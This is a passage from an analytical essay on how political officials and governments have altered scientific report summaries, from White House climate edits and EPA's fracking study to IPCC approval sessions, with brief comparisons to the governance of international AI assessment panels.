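| "potentially severe impacts on goods and services" | "potentially significant (positive or negative) impacts on goods and services" |

Neither edit changes a measurement, but both change how a reader would act on the sentence. Suppose the evidence supports a 90% chance that thawing ground will wreck a town's roads, at a cost of $10 million, and the town could prevent this for $4 million. The expected loss is 0.9 × $10 million, or $9 million, so the town should pay. A council that reads only that thawing "may" wreck the roads might guess at a 30% chance. Its estimate of the expected loss would then be $3 million, less than the cost of prevention, so it would not pay.

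"May" is the better word when the evidence is weak, so readers can judge an edit that adds it only if they know what the evidence supported. In this case, few climate scientists doubted that warming would affect Arctic land in some way.

In the draft, the word "severe" indicated harm and was already hedged with "potentially". After the second edit, readers could no longer tell whether the abrupt changes would be bad.

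Several hedges in one sentence can also add up. One draft stated that model simulations had "demonstrated" that the observed changes were consistent with a significant human contribution. Cooney changed this to "indicated" and put "likely" in front of "consistent". "Consistent" was already a hedge, because the same observations can fit several explanations. If a reader discounts the claim by a fifth for each of the three hedges, their confidence falls from 90% to about 46%. Rick Piltz, who had worked in the program's office, testified that the draft was already quite cautious and that the changes together created "an enhanced sense of scientific uncertainty".

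CEQ also removed nine references to the National Assessment, a 2000 study of how climate change might affect the United States. Cooney testified that he thought a legal settlement barred the administration from mentioning it. But a White House science official had told him in March 2003 that the plaintiffs had withdrawn the lawsuit without any agreement.

The public learned of the edits in June 2005, when *The New York Times* published examples from drafts that Piltz had provided after resigning. Cooney left the White House that month and went to work for ExxonMobil.

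### Cooney's defence

Cooney defended the edits under oath in March 2007. According to the hearing record, the House Oversight Committee's *Allegations of Political Interference with Government Climate Change Science* (2007), he described the documents as policy and budget reports rather than original research. He said he had reviewed them "to align executive branch reports with administration policies" and had relied for the science on a 2001 National Academy of Sciences report, which described large uncertainties in projections of future climate.

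Cooney also said that he had only made recommendations. James Mahoney, a meteorologist who directed the Climate Change Science Program, made the final decisions and rejected many of the recommendations. Cooney (2007) attached to his written testimony a statement by Mahoney that CEQ's edits "did not misstate any scientific fact".

The committee's Republicans agreed with him. Davis (2007), in *Preliminary Minority Views on Draft Committee Report*, pointed out that the Democratic majority had neither interviewed the people Cooney supposedly pressured nor asked outside experts to assess the edits. He also accused the majority of judging edits from 2003 by what scientists knew in 2007. The committee approved its report on a party-line vote, according to the American Institute of Physics (2007).

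Cooney was partly right about policy documents, because an elected government may decide which research to fund, and a research plan naturally focuses on what scientists don't yet know. But whether warming will affect the Arctic is a factual question whose answer doesn't depend on the government's priorities.

Mahoney, a scientist, had the final word on the text, but this protected it less than Cooney suggested. In 2002 CEQ proposed about 110 changes to *Our Changing Planet*, the program's annual report to Congress. Mahoney and a colleague accepted about 80% of them and objected in writing to some of the rest. Cooney wanted to write that better climate models could inform people about effects on ecosystems "in the long run". Mahoney and his colleague replied that research was already providing meaningful information, but the published report still included "in the long run". Mahoney may have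 decided that the phrase wasn't worth disputing further, but he published wording that he had told the White House was wrong.

His statement that the edits misstated no fact may well be true. If something will happen, it is also true that it may happen, so an editor can weaken any true sentence without making it false. Checking only for false statements will never catch such edits.

A better sign is whether the edits all lean the same way, since someone correcting honest mistakes should sometimes find that the text was too cautious. James Hansen, a leading climate scientist at NASA, told the hearing that Cooney's edits consistently raised doubt. The committee's count can't show whether he was right, because it covers only edits that added doubt or played down the human role, and readers can't work out what share of all the edits these were. But Cooney's treatment of another report supports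 Hansen's claim.

### How EPA's climate section disappeared

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) intended its *Report on the Environment* to be its first national picture of the environment. In early 2003, the draft had a section on climate change that several White House offices wanted to change. An official at the budget office wrote to Cooney that the information was "generally not new" but would probably attract bad press.

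Cooney deleted by hand the section's statement that climate change has global consequences for health and the environment. He also deleted a quotation in which the National Research Council explained that human activities were causing greenhouse gases to accumulate and temperatures to rise. The Council is the research arm of the Academy whose report he later cited in his defence. He replaced the quotation with a statement that some activities emit gases that "may affect" the balance of incoming and outgoing radiation, "thereby potentially affecting climate".

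He softened conclusions and also removed evidence. He cut references to reconstructions of past surface temperatures and added a paper, funded by his former employer, that disputed them. In a memo to the vice president's office, he described the paper as a "counterbalance" to the Academy and the IPCC.

Cooney's cover note to EPA read "These changes must be made", and the budget office told the agency that it could make no further changes. EPA staff then set out three options for their head, Christine Todd Whitman:

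- Accept the edits. This was easiest, but EPA would face severe criticism for "poorly representing the science".
- Drop the section. Critics would object to the omission but would have little text to attack.
- Refuse the edits and negotiate. Staff thought that only this could produce a credible section, but that it might antagonise the White House and would probably fail.

Whitman dropped the section, and EPA released the draft report without it in June 2003. *The New York Times* reported the omission that month, using a leaked EPA memo. By the end of 2007, the agency had not issued a final version.

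White House officials denied forcing Whitman's decision. Cooney acknowledged that his note used mandatory language but testified that it was not an order, and he called the review process collegial. CEQ's chairman, James Connaughton, testified that he would have been content to have the scientists reconcile the comments. By his account, Whitman suggested referring the public to a much longer document that 1,300 scientists had helped to write. Davis concluded from this that the decision was Whitman's. She did make the decision, but after the White House had told EPA that the scientists' version was not an option.

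Dropping the section was arguably better than publishing it with the edits. Anyone could see that a report on the environment didn't discuss climate change, and reporters soon asked why. The omission in the hypothetical cyberattack case would be much harder to notice.

EPA dropped the climate section from its yearly air quality report more quietly. The edition covering 2000 had included one, but in August 2002, after Cooney asked why the new draft mentioned climate change at all, EPA agreed to leave it out on the grounds that other government reports covered the subject. The agency also agreed to prepare talking points for use only "if asked".

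### A moved paragraph in a drilling report

A late-night edit by the Obama White House misrepresented what a group of engineers had endorsed, without stating anything false about their work. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, Obama asked the Interior Department for a report on drilling safety within 30 days. Outside experts, including seven named by a member of the National Academy of Engineering, reviewed the report's 22 safety recommendations. Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, separately decided to recommend a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling, which nobody asked the experts to review.

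The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Federal Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling* (2010) traces the edit through emails:

1. At 11:38 p.m. on 26 May, Steve Black, an adviser to Salazar, sent the White House a draft of the executive summary. The moratorium was on the first page. On the second page came a list of the safety recommendations, followed by a paragraph explaining that experts had reviewed "the recommendations contained in this report".
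2. At 2:13 a.m., an aide to Carol Browner, Obama's adviser on energy and climate, returned two edited versions. Both placed the paragraph about the experts directly after the moratorium.
3. Black read the new text and saw no problem with it. The department published the report later that day, with the paragraph still in its new place.

Moving the sentence about the experts did not change its accuracy if "recommendations" meant the 22 in the body of the report. In the sentence's new position, however, "recommendations" appeared to include the moratorium.

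Several of the experts wrote to Louisiana's governor and two senators that the summary implied they had agreed to the moratorium, and that "this is not the case". The department apologised to the experts in a letter of 3 June, and Salazar later apologised in person. That month a federal judge blocked the moratorium and called the passage about the experts misleading.

Everyone the inspectors interviewed at the department said they had edited the summary in a rush and had never meant to imply the experts' support. The engineer who sent the letter and another of the experts accepted this explanation. A third was inclined to believe it but said he did not really know. Occupational Health & Safety's *New Debate Over Administration's Gulf Drilling Ban* (2010) quotes the acting inspector general, Mary Kendall, as concluding that the department had "not definitively violated" the federal law on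 the quality of official information.

The Republican-led House Natural Resources Committee later argued that Kendall's interest in being nominated for the permanent job had compromised her independence. An AI evaluator hoping for its next contract has the same problem. Still, Kendall's office found that the White House edit had caused the false impression, which was inconvenient for the administration.

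The edit changed who appeared to support a policy, whether or not the aide meant it to, but it didn't change any finding about drilling. A developer could mislead readers of an AI evaluation in the same way if its summary put "independent experts reviewed our tests" directly after its own decision to release a model.

### One phrase in a fracking study

The clearest case of a changed conclusion is EPA's study of hydraulic fracturing (fracking), in which companies force water, sand and chemicals into rock to release oil and gas. Congress asked for the study in 2009, and it cost $29 million. *EPA's late changes to fracking study downplayed risk of polluted drinking water* (Scheck and Tong, 2016) uses leaked drafts and released emails to reconstruct the last six weeks before EPA published its draft assessment in June 2015.

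On 24 April the executive summary stated that fracking had contaminated drinking water in "a variety of documented cases", but that the number of documented impacts was "quite low". On 4 May, EPA officials met advisers to President Obama and officials from other departments to agree on their message. By 12 May the summary included a new sentence: "We did not find evidence of widespread, systemic impacts." On 20 May somebody deleted a sentence acknowledging that a low rate of documented impacts did not lessen the effects on people whose water had been affected.

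The press release changed on 3 June, the day before publication. An earlier version opened with "potential vulnerabilities" in drinking water supplies. The published subheading began with the statement that fracking activities "have not led to widespread, systemic impacts" and mentioned vulnerabilities second.

The summary therefore reported that EPA had not found evidence of something, while the press release reported that it had not happened. Suppose fracking had contaminated water near 1% of wells, and inspectors tested 50 wells at random. The chance that they would find no contamination is 0.99^50, or about 61%. They could then truthfully write that they had found no evidence of contamination, but not that there was none, because about 3,000 of the roughly 300,000 fracked wells in the country in 2015 would have contaminated water nearby.

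EPA had particular reason to be careful. It had failed to reach agreement with any company to test water before, during and after drilling, so it often had no earlier samples to compare later ones with. But it knew of 457 fracking-related spills in 11 states between 2006 and 2012, 324 of which had reached soil or water.

Scheck and Tong could not establish who inserted the phrase. Ken Kopocis, a former senior EPA official who had worked on the study, defended it, arguing that scientists have to use some judgement when information is incomplete. The April draft had already described the number of documented impacts as low, but officials added a conclusion about the whole country.

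Oil and gas companies welcomed the phrase, which dominated the news coverage. EPA's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, then reviewed the draft. In August 2016, in a passage quoted by HuffPost, the board found that EPA "did not support quantitatively" its conclusion. It also found that the main findings in the summary appeared inconsistent with the data in the body. The board's chair, Peter Thorne, said the board had asked EPA to define "systemic" and "widespread" and supply numbers to match. EPA's head, Gina McCarthy, said four members with ties to oil and gas dissented.

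EPA dropped the phrase from the final report on 13 December 2016. It announced in a new press release that fracking "can impact drinking water resources under some circumstances". EPA's science adviser, Thomas Burke, said the old sentence "could not be quantitatively supported" and insisted that scientists had decided both to include it and to remove it. *EPA reverses course, highlights fracking contamination of drinking water* (Scheck and Tong, 2016) also reported that the American Petroleum Institute called the reversal "beyond absurd" and complained that the administration had made it on its way out of office.

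Timing alone is weak evidence that the second change was political too. EPA acknowledged in the final assessment that the available data did not allow it to estimate how often fracking affected drinking water nationally. Without that estimate, the agency could not say whether the impacts were widespread, so deleting the sentence was the right correction. The deletion didn't establish that the impacts were widespread, though some environmentalists read it that way. *New Blog* (2016), from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, pointed out that most of the final report differed little from the draft. One sentence in the summary had shaped how people understood a report of hundreds of pages.

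At least one member of the advisory board, Thomas Young, had not known about the late changes. The board could still compare the summary with the evidence in the body of the report, without knowing who had written the sentence or why. But its advice came 14 months after the draft's release, and EPA took another four months to issue the correction.

### Pressure on the CDC's weekly report

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes many of its findings first in the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*, which doctors and health departments read for early news of outbreaks. Political appointees had traditionally left its contents to the agency's scientists. In September 2020, during the covid pandemic, Politico reported that communications officials at the Department of Health and Human Services had demanded to see the reports before publication and asked for changes.

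Paul Alexander, an adviser to the department's chief spokesman, Michael Caputo, had emailed the CDC's director, Robert Redfield, on 8 August. He accused the agency of using the reports to attack the administration and wanted it to stop publishing them until he could review them. One of his complaints was about how the CDC described covid's risks to children, at a time when President Trump wanted schools to reopen. Caputo defended Alexander and said some of the agency's reports were politically motivated.

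It is less clear that this pressure changed any findings. Redfield told the Senate that nobody had compromised the report's scientific integrity. In December the report's editor, Charlotte Kent, told congressional investigators that she had been told to delete Alexander's email and understood that the instruction came from Redfield. Redfield replied that he had told staff to ignore Alexander's comments. Kent also described a short delay to an article on an outbreak at a summer camp in Georgia. The health department pointed out that she had repeatedly denied any political interference in the report. In 2022 Democratic staff on a House subcommittee concluded that appointees had tried to alter, delay or rebut more than a dozen CDC publications, and had sometimes succeeded.

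The CDC's scientists had more protection than the people who wrote the climate plan. The weekly report had its own editor and an established scientific review. Alexander had no recognised role in that process, whereas Cooney had one in the climate plan through the White House's ordinary review of agency documents.

### Changes in 2025

The second Trump administration has altered agencies' public statements more openly. On 19 November 2025 the CDC rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism. It had previously told parents that studies showed no link. On the new page, it said that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" was "not an evidence-based claim" because studies had not ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told *The New York Times* that he had personally ordered the change. He acknowledged that large studies of the measles, mumps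 and rubella vaccine had found no link but said that researchers had not studied other infant vaccines well enough.

Like Cooney's edits, this one relies on uncertainty, but it goes further. No set of studies can rule out a small effect, so an agency that required them to do so could never tell the public that anything is safe. The page also used a gap in the research on some vaccines to justify withdrawing a conclusion based on strong evidence about others. It kept its old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", but added an asterisk and a note saying that the heading remained because of an agreement with the Republican chairman of the Senate health committee.

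EPA rewrote its page on the causes of climate change around the same time. That December, the Associated Press reported that the page no longer mentioned fossil fuels and listed only natural causes, such as changes in the Earth's orbit. Such a list misleads readers about why the planet is warming now, even if every cause on it is real. Archived copies of the old page made the change easy to prove.

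In other cases, officials stopped work before there was much text to edit. ProPublica reported in March 2025 that CDC leaders had ordered staff not to release an assessment in which the agency's forecasters found a high risk of catching measles near outbreaks where vaccination rates were lagging. A spokesperson said the assessment contained nothing new for the public. In April the administration dismissed the nearly 400 people writing the next National Climate Assessment, which Congress requires every four years. That summer, the government took down the website that carried the earlier editions. Energy Secretary Chris Wright then said the administration was reviewing those editions and would publish updated versions.

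When officials dismiss a report's authors instead of editing the report, an inspector has no altered sentences to find. But dismissals attract immediate attention, which may be why officials who want to avoid a public dispute prefer to edit.

### Which parts of a report officials change

In most of these cases, officials left the underlying data intact and changed the text interpreting it. The spreadsheet of spills stayed in EPA's fracking study, while the summary and press release became more reassuring. The wording of the 22 safety recommendations in the drilling report did not change. Changing data would mean altering tables that many scientists had worked on and could recognise. A summary is short, few people handle it, and political officials usually have an accepted role in approving it.

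Summaries are also finished last. White House staff moved the paragraph about the drilling experts in the middle of the night, and the experts had reviewed a draft of the report but not the final summary. EPA's press officers exchanged many emails between 4 and 11 p.m. the day before the fracking announcement. An outside review therefore protects a report only if it covers the summary and press release and nobody can change them afterwards without telling the reviewers.

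Cooney's edits to two documents are exceptions to this pattern. He edited the body of a plan more than 330 pages long and removed evidence about past temperatures from EPA's environment report. Both documents described science for a general audience and did not include the original data, which made them easier to change than a research paper and more likely to reach decision-makers.

Drafts revealed the changes to the climate plan and the fracking study. In the drilling case, the experts knew what they had reviewed, so they could contradict the summary within days. The advisory board found the unsupported claim about fracking by reading the whole report. In each case, someone had something to compare with the published text, which readers of an AI evaluation rarely have.

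### How far the known cases can be trusted

Nobody knows how often officials alter findings. The cases above became public because somebody leaked a draft, Congress demanded emails, or an expert complained. When an official persuades a scientist by phone to drop a sentence, or the scientist never writes it, no edited draft exists. The known cases could therefore be a small fraction of the total.

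These cases could also make political editing look worse than it usually is. Investigators and reporters look for outrageous examples, and a committee has more reason to publicise the other party's failures than its own. There is no count of the reports that the same reviews left unharmed or improved.

In January 2007 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, presented the House Oversight Committee with a survey of federal climate scientists. The committee reported that 150 of them had personally experienced at least one incident of political interference in the previous five years, and that they described at least 435 incidents in all. Among those who responded, 46% had perceived or experienced pressure to remove terms such as "climate change". Scientists with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, and the survey relied on respondents' own judgement of what counted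 as interference. Still, it suggests that such editing was not limited to the official who edited the strategic plan.

### Edits that officials may properly make

Davis argued that a report on political interference in climate *policy* would sound ridiculous, because making policy is political officials' job. Voters didn't elect the scientists at EPA or Interior, and a president may decide that the country should drill less or fund different research. Officials may also correct errors, ask for plainer language and check that agencies don't accidentally contradict each other.

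Many government reports mix policy with findings. A practical way to separate them is to ask whether a measurement could show a sentence to be wrong. If one could, as with "warming will affect Arctic land areas", scientists should decide the wording, and an official who disagrees should have to produce evidence. The Secretary should decide the wording of a sentence such as "the Secretary recommends a six-month halt to drilling", which no measurement could refute. White House staff made the drilling report misleading by putting the two kinds of sentence side by side, so that the experts seemed to support the recommendation.

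Separate sections with named authors would have prevented that. Salazar could have announced the moratorium under his own name and noted that the experts had not reviewed it. The administration could have published the climate plan's scientific background as its scientists wrote it, then set out its research priorities and doubts in a separate chapter. Readers would still have learned what the White House thought about the uncertainties, and they would have known that those views came from the White House.

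## What government approval has done to climate summaries

White House officials edited climate reports in private, for one government. At the IPCC, more than 100 governments edit a summary in front of one another, with its authors in the room. Supporters of this line-by-line approval say it makes summaries clearer and harder for governments to disown, while critics say it lets governments delete what they find inconvenient. The critics' best evidence is the 2014 session on cutting emissions.

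### The figures that disappeared in Berlin

Delegates from 107 governments met in Berlin on 7 April 2014, with six days to approve a summary of about 30 pages. They spent much of the week on figures that sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups. The figures showed that emissions from upper-middle-income countries, including China, had risen sharply in the previous decade. Governments were preparing for the 2015 climate treaty talks in Paris, where they would argue over how much emerging economies should do.

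According to Gutiérrez, Kosolapova and colleagues (2014) in *Summary of the Twelfth Session of Working Group III*, the authors defended the figures by saying that income was the most important determinant of emissions among the indicators they had assessed, and that four groups kept similar countries together. Raman presents the other side in *Contentious issues at the Berlin climate change meeting* and names 15 countries that objected, including China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. Raman works for the Third World Network, an advocacy group focused on developing countries.

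Part of their objection was scientific. The authors had kept each country in one income group from 1970 to 2010, even if it had grown much richer. Suppose two poor countries each emitted 10 units in 1970. By 2010, one has become a middle-income country and emits 40, while the other is still poor and emits 10. If we group them by their 2010 income, middle-income emissions quadrupled and low-income emissions stayed flat. If we group them by their 1970 income, both are in the poor group, and its emissions rose to two and a half times their 1970 level. Both descriptions are accurate, but grouping countries by their 2010 income partly sorts them by the growth being measured.

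That was a good reason to add a caveat or a second figure. But the objectors rejected a clarifying footnote, and on the last day several of them rejected the authors' offer to remove the word "income" from everything except a note on method. The objectors also worried that rich countries would use the figures to divide developing countries in the treaty talks. According to Raman, some developed countries did call the information the "weapon" they needed.

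On Friday evening Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the session's three co-chairs, reported that there was no agreement. The delegates deleted three figures, part of a fourth, and two and a half paragraphs. Some of this material had little to do with income, including a figure that sorted emissions by region and text on the difference between counting emissions where people make goods and where they use them.

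The authors then asked to keep references to the parts of the full report that contained the missing figures. Broome, a moral philosopher who was one of the report's authors, describes what followed in *At the IPCC*. Saudi Arabia objected to the references. The Netherlands offered to list the figures in a footnote recording its own objection, but this failed. Some time after 4:15 a.m., Brazil proposed attaching a note to every chapter that mentioned income groups, warning that they were not necessarily relevant to policymaking. That failed too, and the references were removed.

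Losing the references was arguably worse than losing the figures. Readers can't check a sentence against its chapter if governments have removed both the sentence and the reference. Everything, including the income groups, remained in the full report of about 2,000 pages and its Technical Summary of about 100, and twelve developing countries could only register reservations. An expert would know to look there for the data, but a minister's adviser who read only the approved summary would have no sign that anything was missing.

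### Two pages on international cooperation

Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, co-led the chapter on international cooperation. Delegates reached his part of the summary at about 10 p.m. on the Friday and could not agree on how to describe the UN climate convention. Several developing countries wanted to call it the "primary" forum for dealing with climate change, and the United States refused. The co-chairs sent the whole section to a small group and gave the group two hours.

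In a letter of complaint to the IPCC co-chairs, published in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?*, Stavins (2014) wrote that government delegates had deleted almost 75% of the text they were reviewing, including nearly all the explanations and examples under the headings. Sometimes one or two countries were enough to get a sentence removed. Several of the delegates, perhaps most, also negotiated climate treaties, so they had to approve a critical review of research on their own agreements. Stavins called this "an irreconcilable conflict of interest". In a later post for Resources, *Understanding the IPCC*, he added that governments had not questioned the science in the passages they cut.

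According to one surviving sentence, the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, offers lessons on participation and environmental effectiveness, among other things. The sentence is consistent with the chapter, but it leaves out the lessons themselves, so a policymaker would learn almost nothing from it.

Stavins did not blame any particular country, and said that rich and poor governments had behaved similarly. He also stressed that his chapter was untouched. The co-chairs' reply, the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014), made the same point and added that the authors had agreed to the final text. They did so after midnight, when the likely alternative was to lose the section.

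Authors have some bargaining power. Broome and his colleagues spent three and a half days negotiating one page on ethics and related questions. A delegate warned them privately that his government was close to deleting all of it. They replied that if that happened, they would no longer be authors of the summary and could tell the press whatever they liked. They added that the IPCC had been making a show of including ethics. The section survived, though Broome thought the delegates had "mauled" it. Stavins's section lacked this protection because few newspapers would have reported the deletion of paragraphs on treaty design.

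### Other edits from the same week

Governments also changed many sentences that stayed in. These four changes come from Gutiérrez and colleagues and Raman:

| Subject | Draft | Approved summary |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emitted since 1750 | "More than half" came in the last 40 years | "About half" came in the last 40 years |
| Subsidies | Cutting fossil fuel subsidies can reduce emissions "at negative social cost" | Cutting subsidies "in various sectors" can reduce emissions |
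| Growth in emissions, 2000 to 2010 | About 75% came from energy supply and industry | 47% came from energy supply, 30% from industry, 11% from transport and 3% from buildings |
| Private companies | They can play an important role in cutting emissions | They play central roles in causing emissions as well as in cutting them |

The first change slightly softened the claim. The draft gave the figures as about 1,100 billion tonnes out of 2,000 billion, or 55%, so "more than half" was correct. China questioned the authors' high confidence in the claim, and the approved summary dropped both the figures and "more than half".

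After objections led by Saudi Arabia, the second change removed the finding that governments could cut emissions at "negative social cost" from the draft sentence. "Negative social cost" means that society would be better off overall.

The last two changes improved the text. Saudi Arabia objected to the sentence about energy and industry, probably because it sells oil, but the revised sentence was more precise and still put energy supply first. Malaysia was right that the draft had described companies only as part of the solution. Bolivia, which opposed technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air, got a clear warning that their availability and scale are uncertain. Delegates with political motives can therefore make a summary more accurate if the authors hold them to the evidence. They did the most damage when they deleted passages because they couldn't agree on the wording.

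### Three readings in *Science*

In July 2014 the journal *Science* published three articles by people who had worked on the report. In the first, David Victor, a political scientist and one of the report's authors, and two colleagues complained that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had agreed were robust. Howard (2014), in *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies*, quotes Victor as saying that ideally diplomats and scientists would be more firmly separated. But he could not imagine governments agreeing to that, and he advised the public to look more to national assessments.

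By contrast, Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014) argued in *Political implications of data presentation* that government approval distinguishes the IPCC's reports from many other technical reports, and that insulating the summary from governments would make it less relevant to policy. They wanted IPCC authors and governments to talk more, and earlier.

Edenhofer and his colleague Jan Minx thought the real difficulty was that facts and values are hard to separate in research on climate policy. They compared scientists to mapmakers, who chart several routes and state the assumptions behind each, and politicians to navigators, who choose one. In *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), a statement from his Potsdam research institute, PIK, Edenhofer denied that the document had become a summary *by* policymakers.

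Victor and Dubash disagree partly over whether earlier talks would have saved the figures. Victor called the idea "overly optimistic", because almost none of the 38,000 comments on the drafts had hinted at the coming fight. But there had been a warning in March. Raman reports that governments at a session in Yokohama on the effects of climate change replaced similar income groups with "developed" and "developing" countries. Governments may not put their most sensitive objections in writing, which would be a reason to talk to them sooner.

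The carbon budget, whose authors had prepared for objections, also supports Dubash's argument. *Changing climate change* reports that China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed it at the 2013 session on physical science, but the budget was approved, reportedly after every other part of that summary. Preparation might have helped less in Berlin, where the figures singled out particular groups of countries. The mapmakers' approach might not have worked well there either, since delegates also deleted the figure that used regions.

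### The 1995 dispute over chapter 8

In Berlin, governments edited the summary but not the chapters. In an earlier dispute, critics accused a scientist of rewriting a chapter to fit a summary that governments had negotiated.

In November 1995 governments met in Madrid to approve the physical science summary of the IPCC's second assessment. Chapter 8 dealt with whether people were already changing the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted its conclusion, and delegates tried many adjectives before agreeing that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". Benjamin Santer, an American climate scientist and the chapter's lead author, revised the chapter after the meeting. The published version left out several cautious sentences from the October draft, including a statement that none of the studies cited showed clear evidence that greenhouse gases had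 caused the observed changes.

Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, attacked the changes in *The Wall Street Journal* in June 1996. He wrote that he had never seen a more disturbing corruption of peer review. An industry group, the Global Climate Coalition, made similar accusations.

Santer and about 40 other scientists replied in the same newspaper later that month. They said he had made the changes in response to comments from governments and scientists, as the IPCC's rules required, and that nobody had put political pressure on him. He had cut a closing summary because no other chapter had one. The chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length, and its main conclusion had not changed. They added that Seitz had taken no part in the assessment and had not contacted its authors.

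Santer's account is more convincing. The October draft already contained the conclusion that the evidence pointed towards a human influence, so he did not need to reverse a finding to match the summary. But Seitz's complaint exposed a weakness in the procedure, because readers had no official list of what had changed after the governments met. The IPCC now requires such a list and has since added review editors, who check that authors deal properly with comments.

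In another dispute over the same assessment, governments changed how the summary described research in which economists had put different values on a statistical life in different countries. Gutiérrez and colleagues recall that some authors then dissociated themselves from the summary.

### Counting the changes

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compares drafts with final texts for all eight summaries from the 2007 and 2013–14 assessments, starting from the draft that governments receive for written comment. The comparison helps show what approval usually does, which accounts of bad nights in Berlin can't.

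All eight summaries grew during approval, by between 17% and 53%. In six of them, the IPCC deleted between 7 and 17 words for every 100 it added. The other two came out of unusually tense sessions. The IPCC deleted 47 words for every 100 it added to the 2007 summary on the effects of climate change, and 33 for every 100 it added to the Berlin summary.

Politically sensitive passages often grew too. The text on cumulative emissions, which underlies the carbon budget, grew from 145 words to 275, and the text on global economic damage grew from 113 to 259. The Berlin section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233, a cut of 66%. Stavins's figure is higher because he measured from a later draft.

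For one summary, on the effects of climate change in 2014, the researchers classified every change. They found 886. The authors had made 598 of them before the session, mostly in response to written comments, and the other 288 came during the session. The researchers gave each change up to two purposes. The table shows the main ones as shares of all the purposes at each stage:

| Purpose of the change | Before the session | During the session |
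|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| Explanation | 12% | 14% |
| More complete examples and concepts | 8% | 15% |
| Relevance to policy | 6% | 15% |
| Emphasis and balance | 12% | 17% |
| Degree of qualification | 5% | 6% |

About two-thirds of the changes therefore came before anybody had to reach consensus. This suggests that written comments, which don't give governments a veto, provide much of the benefit that defenders credit to approval. The session itself mainly added examples and details that policymakers wanted.

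The study is less informative about softening. Of the 288 changes made during the session, 34 concerned how heavily to qualify a statement, but the count doesn't show whether those changes made the statements weaker or stronger. The researchers also judged the purpose of each change themselves, and one of them, Chris Field, had co-chaired the group that produced the summary. They knew the reasons for the edits better than an outsider could, but they also had a stake in finding the edits sensible. They published their list of changes, so someone else could reclassify them.

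Length is a poor measure of a summary's quality. The Berlin summary grew by 27% overall even though it lost its most contested findings. Its section on approaches to cutting emissions, which covers ethics, grew by 13%, yet Broome thought the delegates had diminished what it said about ethics. Raman disagreed, and thought the final text on fairness and development was much improved.

### The 2023 session

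The IPCC last approved a summary for policymakers in March 2023, for the report that combined its sixth round of assessments. The session in Interlaken, Switzerland, ran two days over schedule. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that Finland tried to add a line naming fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, and that Saudi Arabia kept it out.

Field described this imbalance in the Associated Press' *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014). He said that scientists can move findings into or out of a summary, whereas governments have a "one-way valve" and can only take them out. A government can propose an addition, as Finland did, but any government can block a finding by objecting. Over many sentences, this makes a summary more cautious than the scientists would have made it, even if most governments want it to be bolder.

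The approved text still stated that existing fossil fuel infrastructure, if it keeps operating as usual, will emit more carbon dioxide than the remaining budget for 1.5°C allows. Readers could infer Finland's point from that, though the summary never stated it as plainly.

### An environment report without an approved summary

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has published its *Global Environment Outlook* since 1997, with a summary that governments negotiate line by line. In late October 2025, governments met for five days but failed to approve the summary of the seventh edition. According to eNCA's *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report*, this was the first time they had failed to approve one. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels.

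The United States had not attended the meeting. A participant quoted in e-mc2.gr's *U.S., Other Petrostates ‘Hijack the Process’, Derail Consensus on UN Environment Report* said American officials joined by teleconference at the very end and announced they could not agree with most of the report. Under a consensus rule, a government can block a text it did not help negotiate.

UNEP published the full report anyway on 9 December. It is about 1,240 pages long and was written by 287 scientists from 82 countries. UNEP issued an executive summary and key messages in place of the negotiated summary. Its director, Inger Andersen, called the failure regrettable but said the integrity of the report was beyond question.

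The lack of agreement soon affected how governments treated the Outlook. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025) records that governments meeting in Nairobi that week for the UN Environment Assembly could not agree on how to refer to the Outlook in their decisions. They left it out of the decision on UNEP's strategy, although ministers welcomed its launch in a declaration. The Outlook's scientists lost the government endorsement that the authors in Berlin had kept by giving up findings. But they kept their own findings, so the Outlook was more useful to an adviser who wanted to know what the scientists had concluded.

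### How the international AI panels handle governments

Two international bodies now assess research on AI in roughly the way the IPCC assesses research on climate, and neither gives governments line-by-line approval.

The *International AI Safety Report* came out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair, Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording. Countries nominate members of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. Countries that still disagree with a near-final version can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix, but they can't stop publication.

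The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), states that its independent experts "collectively had full discretion" over its content. Thirty nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominated a panel member. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a web page about the panel, still presented the same rules in July 2025, when work on the second edition was under way. The United States declined to back the second edition, but it still came out in February 2026. Under the IPCC's rules, an American objection could have removed sentences or prevented agreement on a summary.

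However, no government has committed itself to anything in the report, so an official can dismiss a conclusion as the opinion of Bengio and his colleagues. The report also depends heavily on one person's judgement, because a chair with the final word could tone down a finding as easily as a government could. Governments keep some influence through money and staff. The British government commissioned the report and chose Bengio, and its AI Security Institute hosts the secretariat, even though the report also assesses the institute's own research.

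The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Under its founding resolution, 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and produce an annual summary report that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe it. The panel presents the report for discussion at a meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution does not provide for governments to approve the text.

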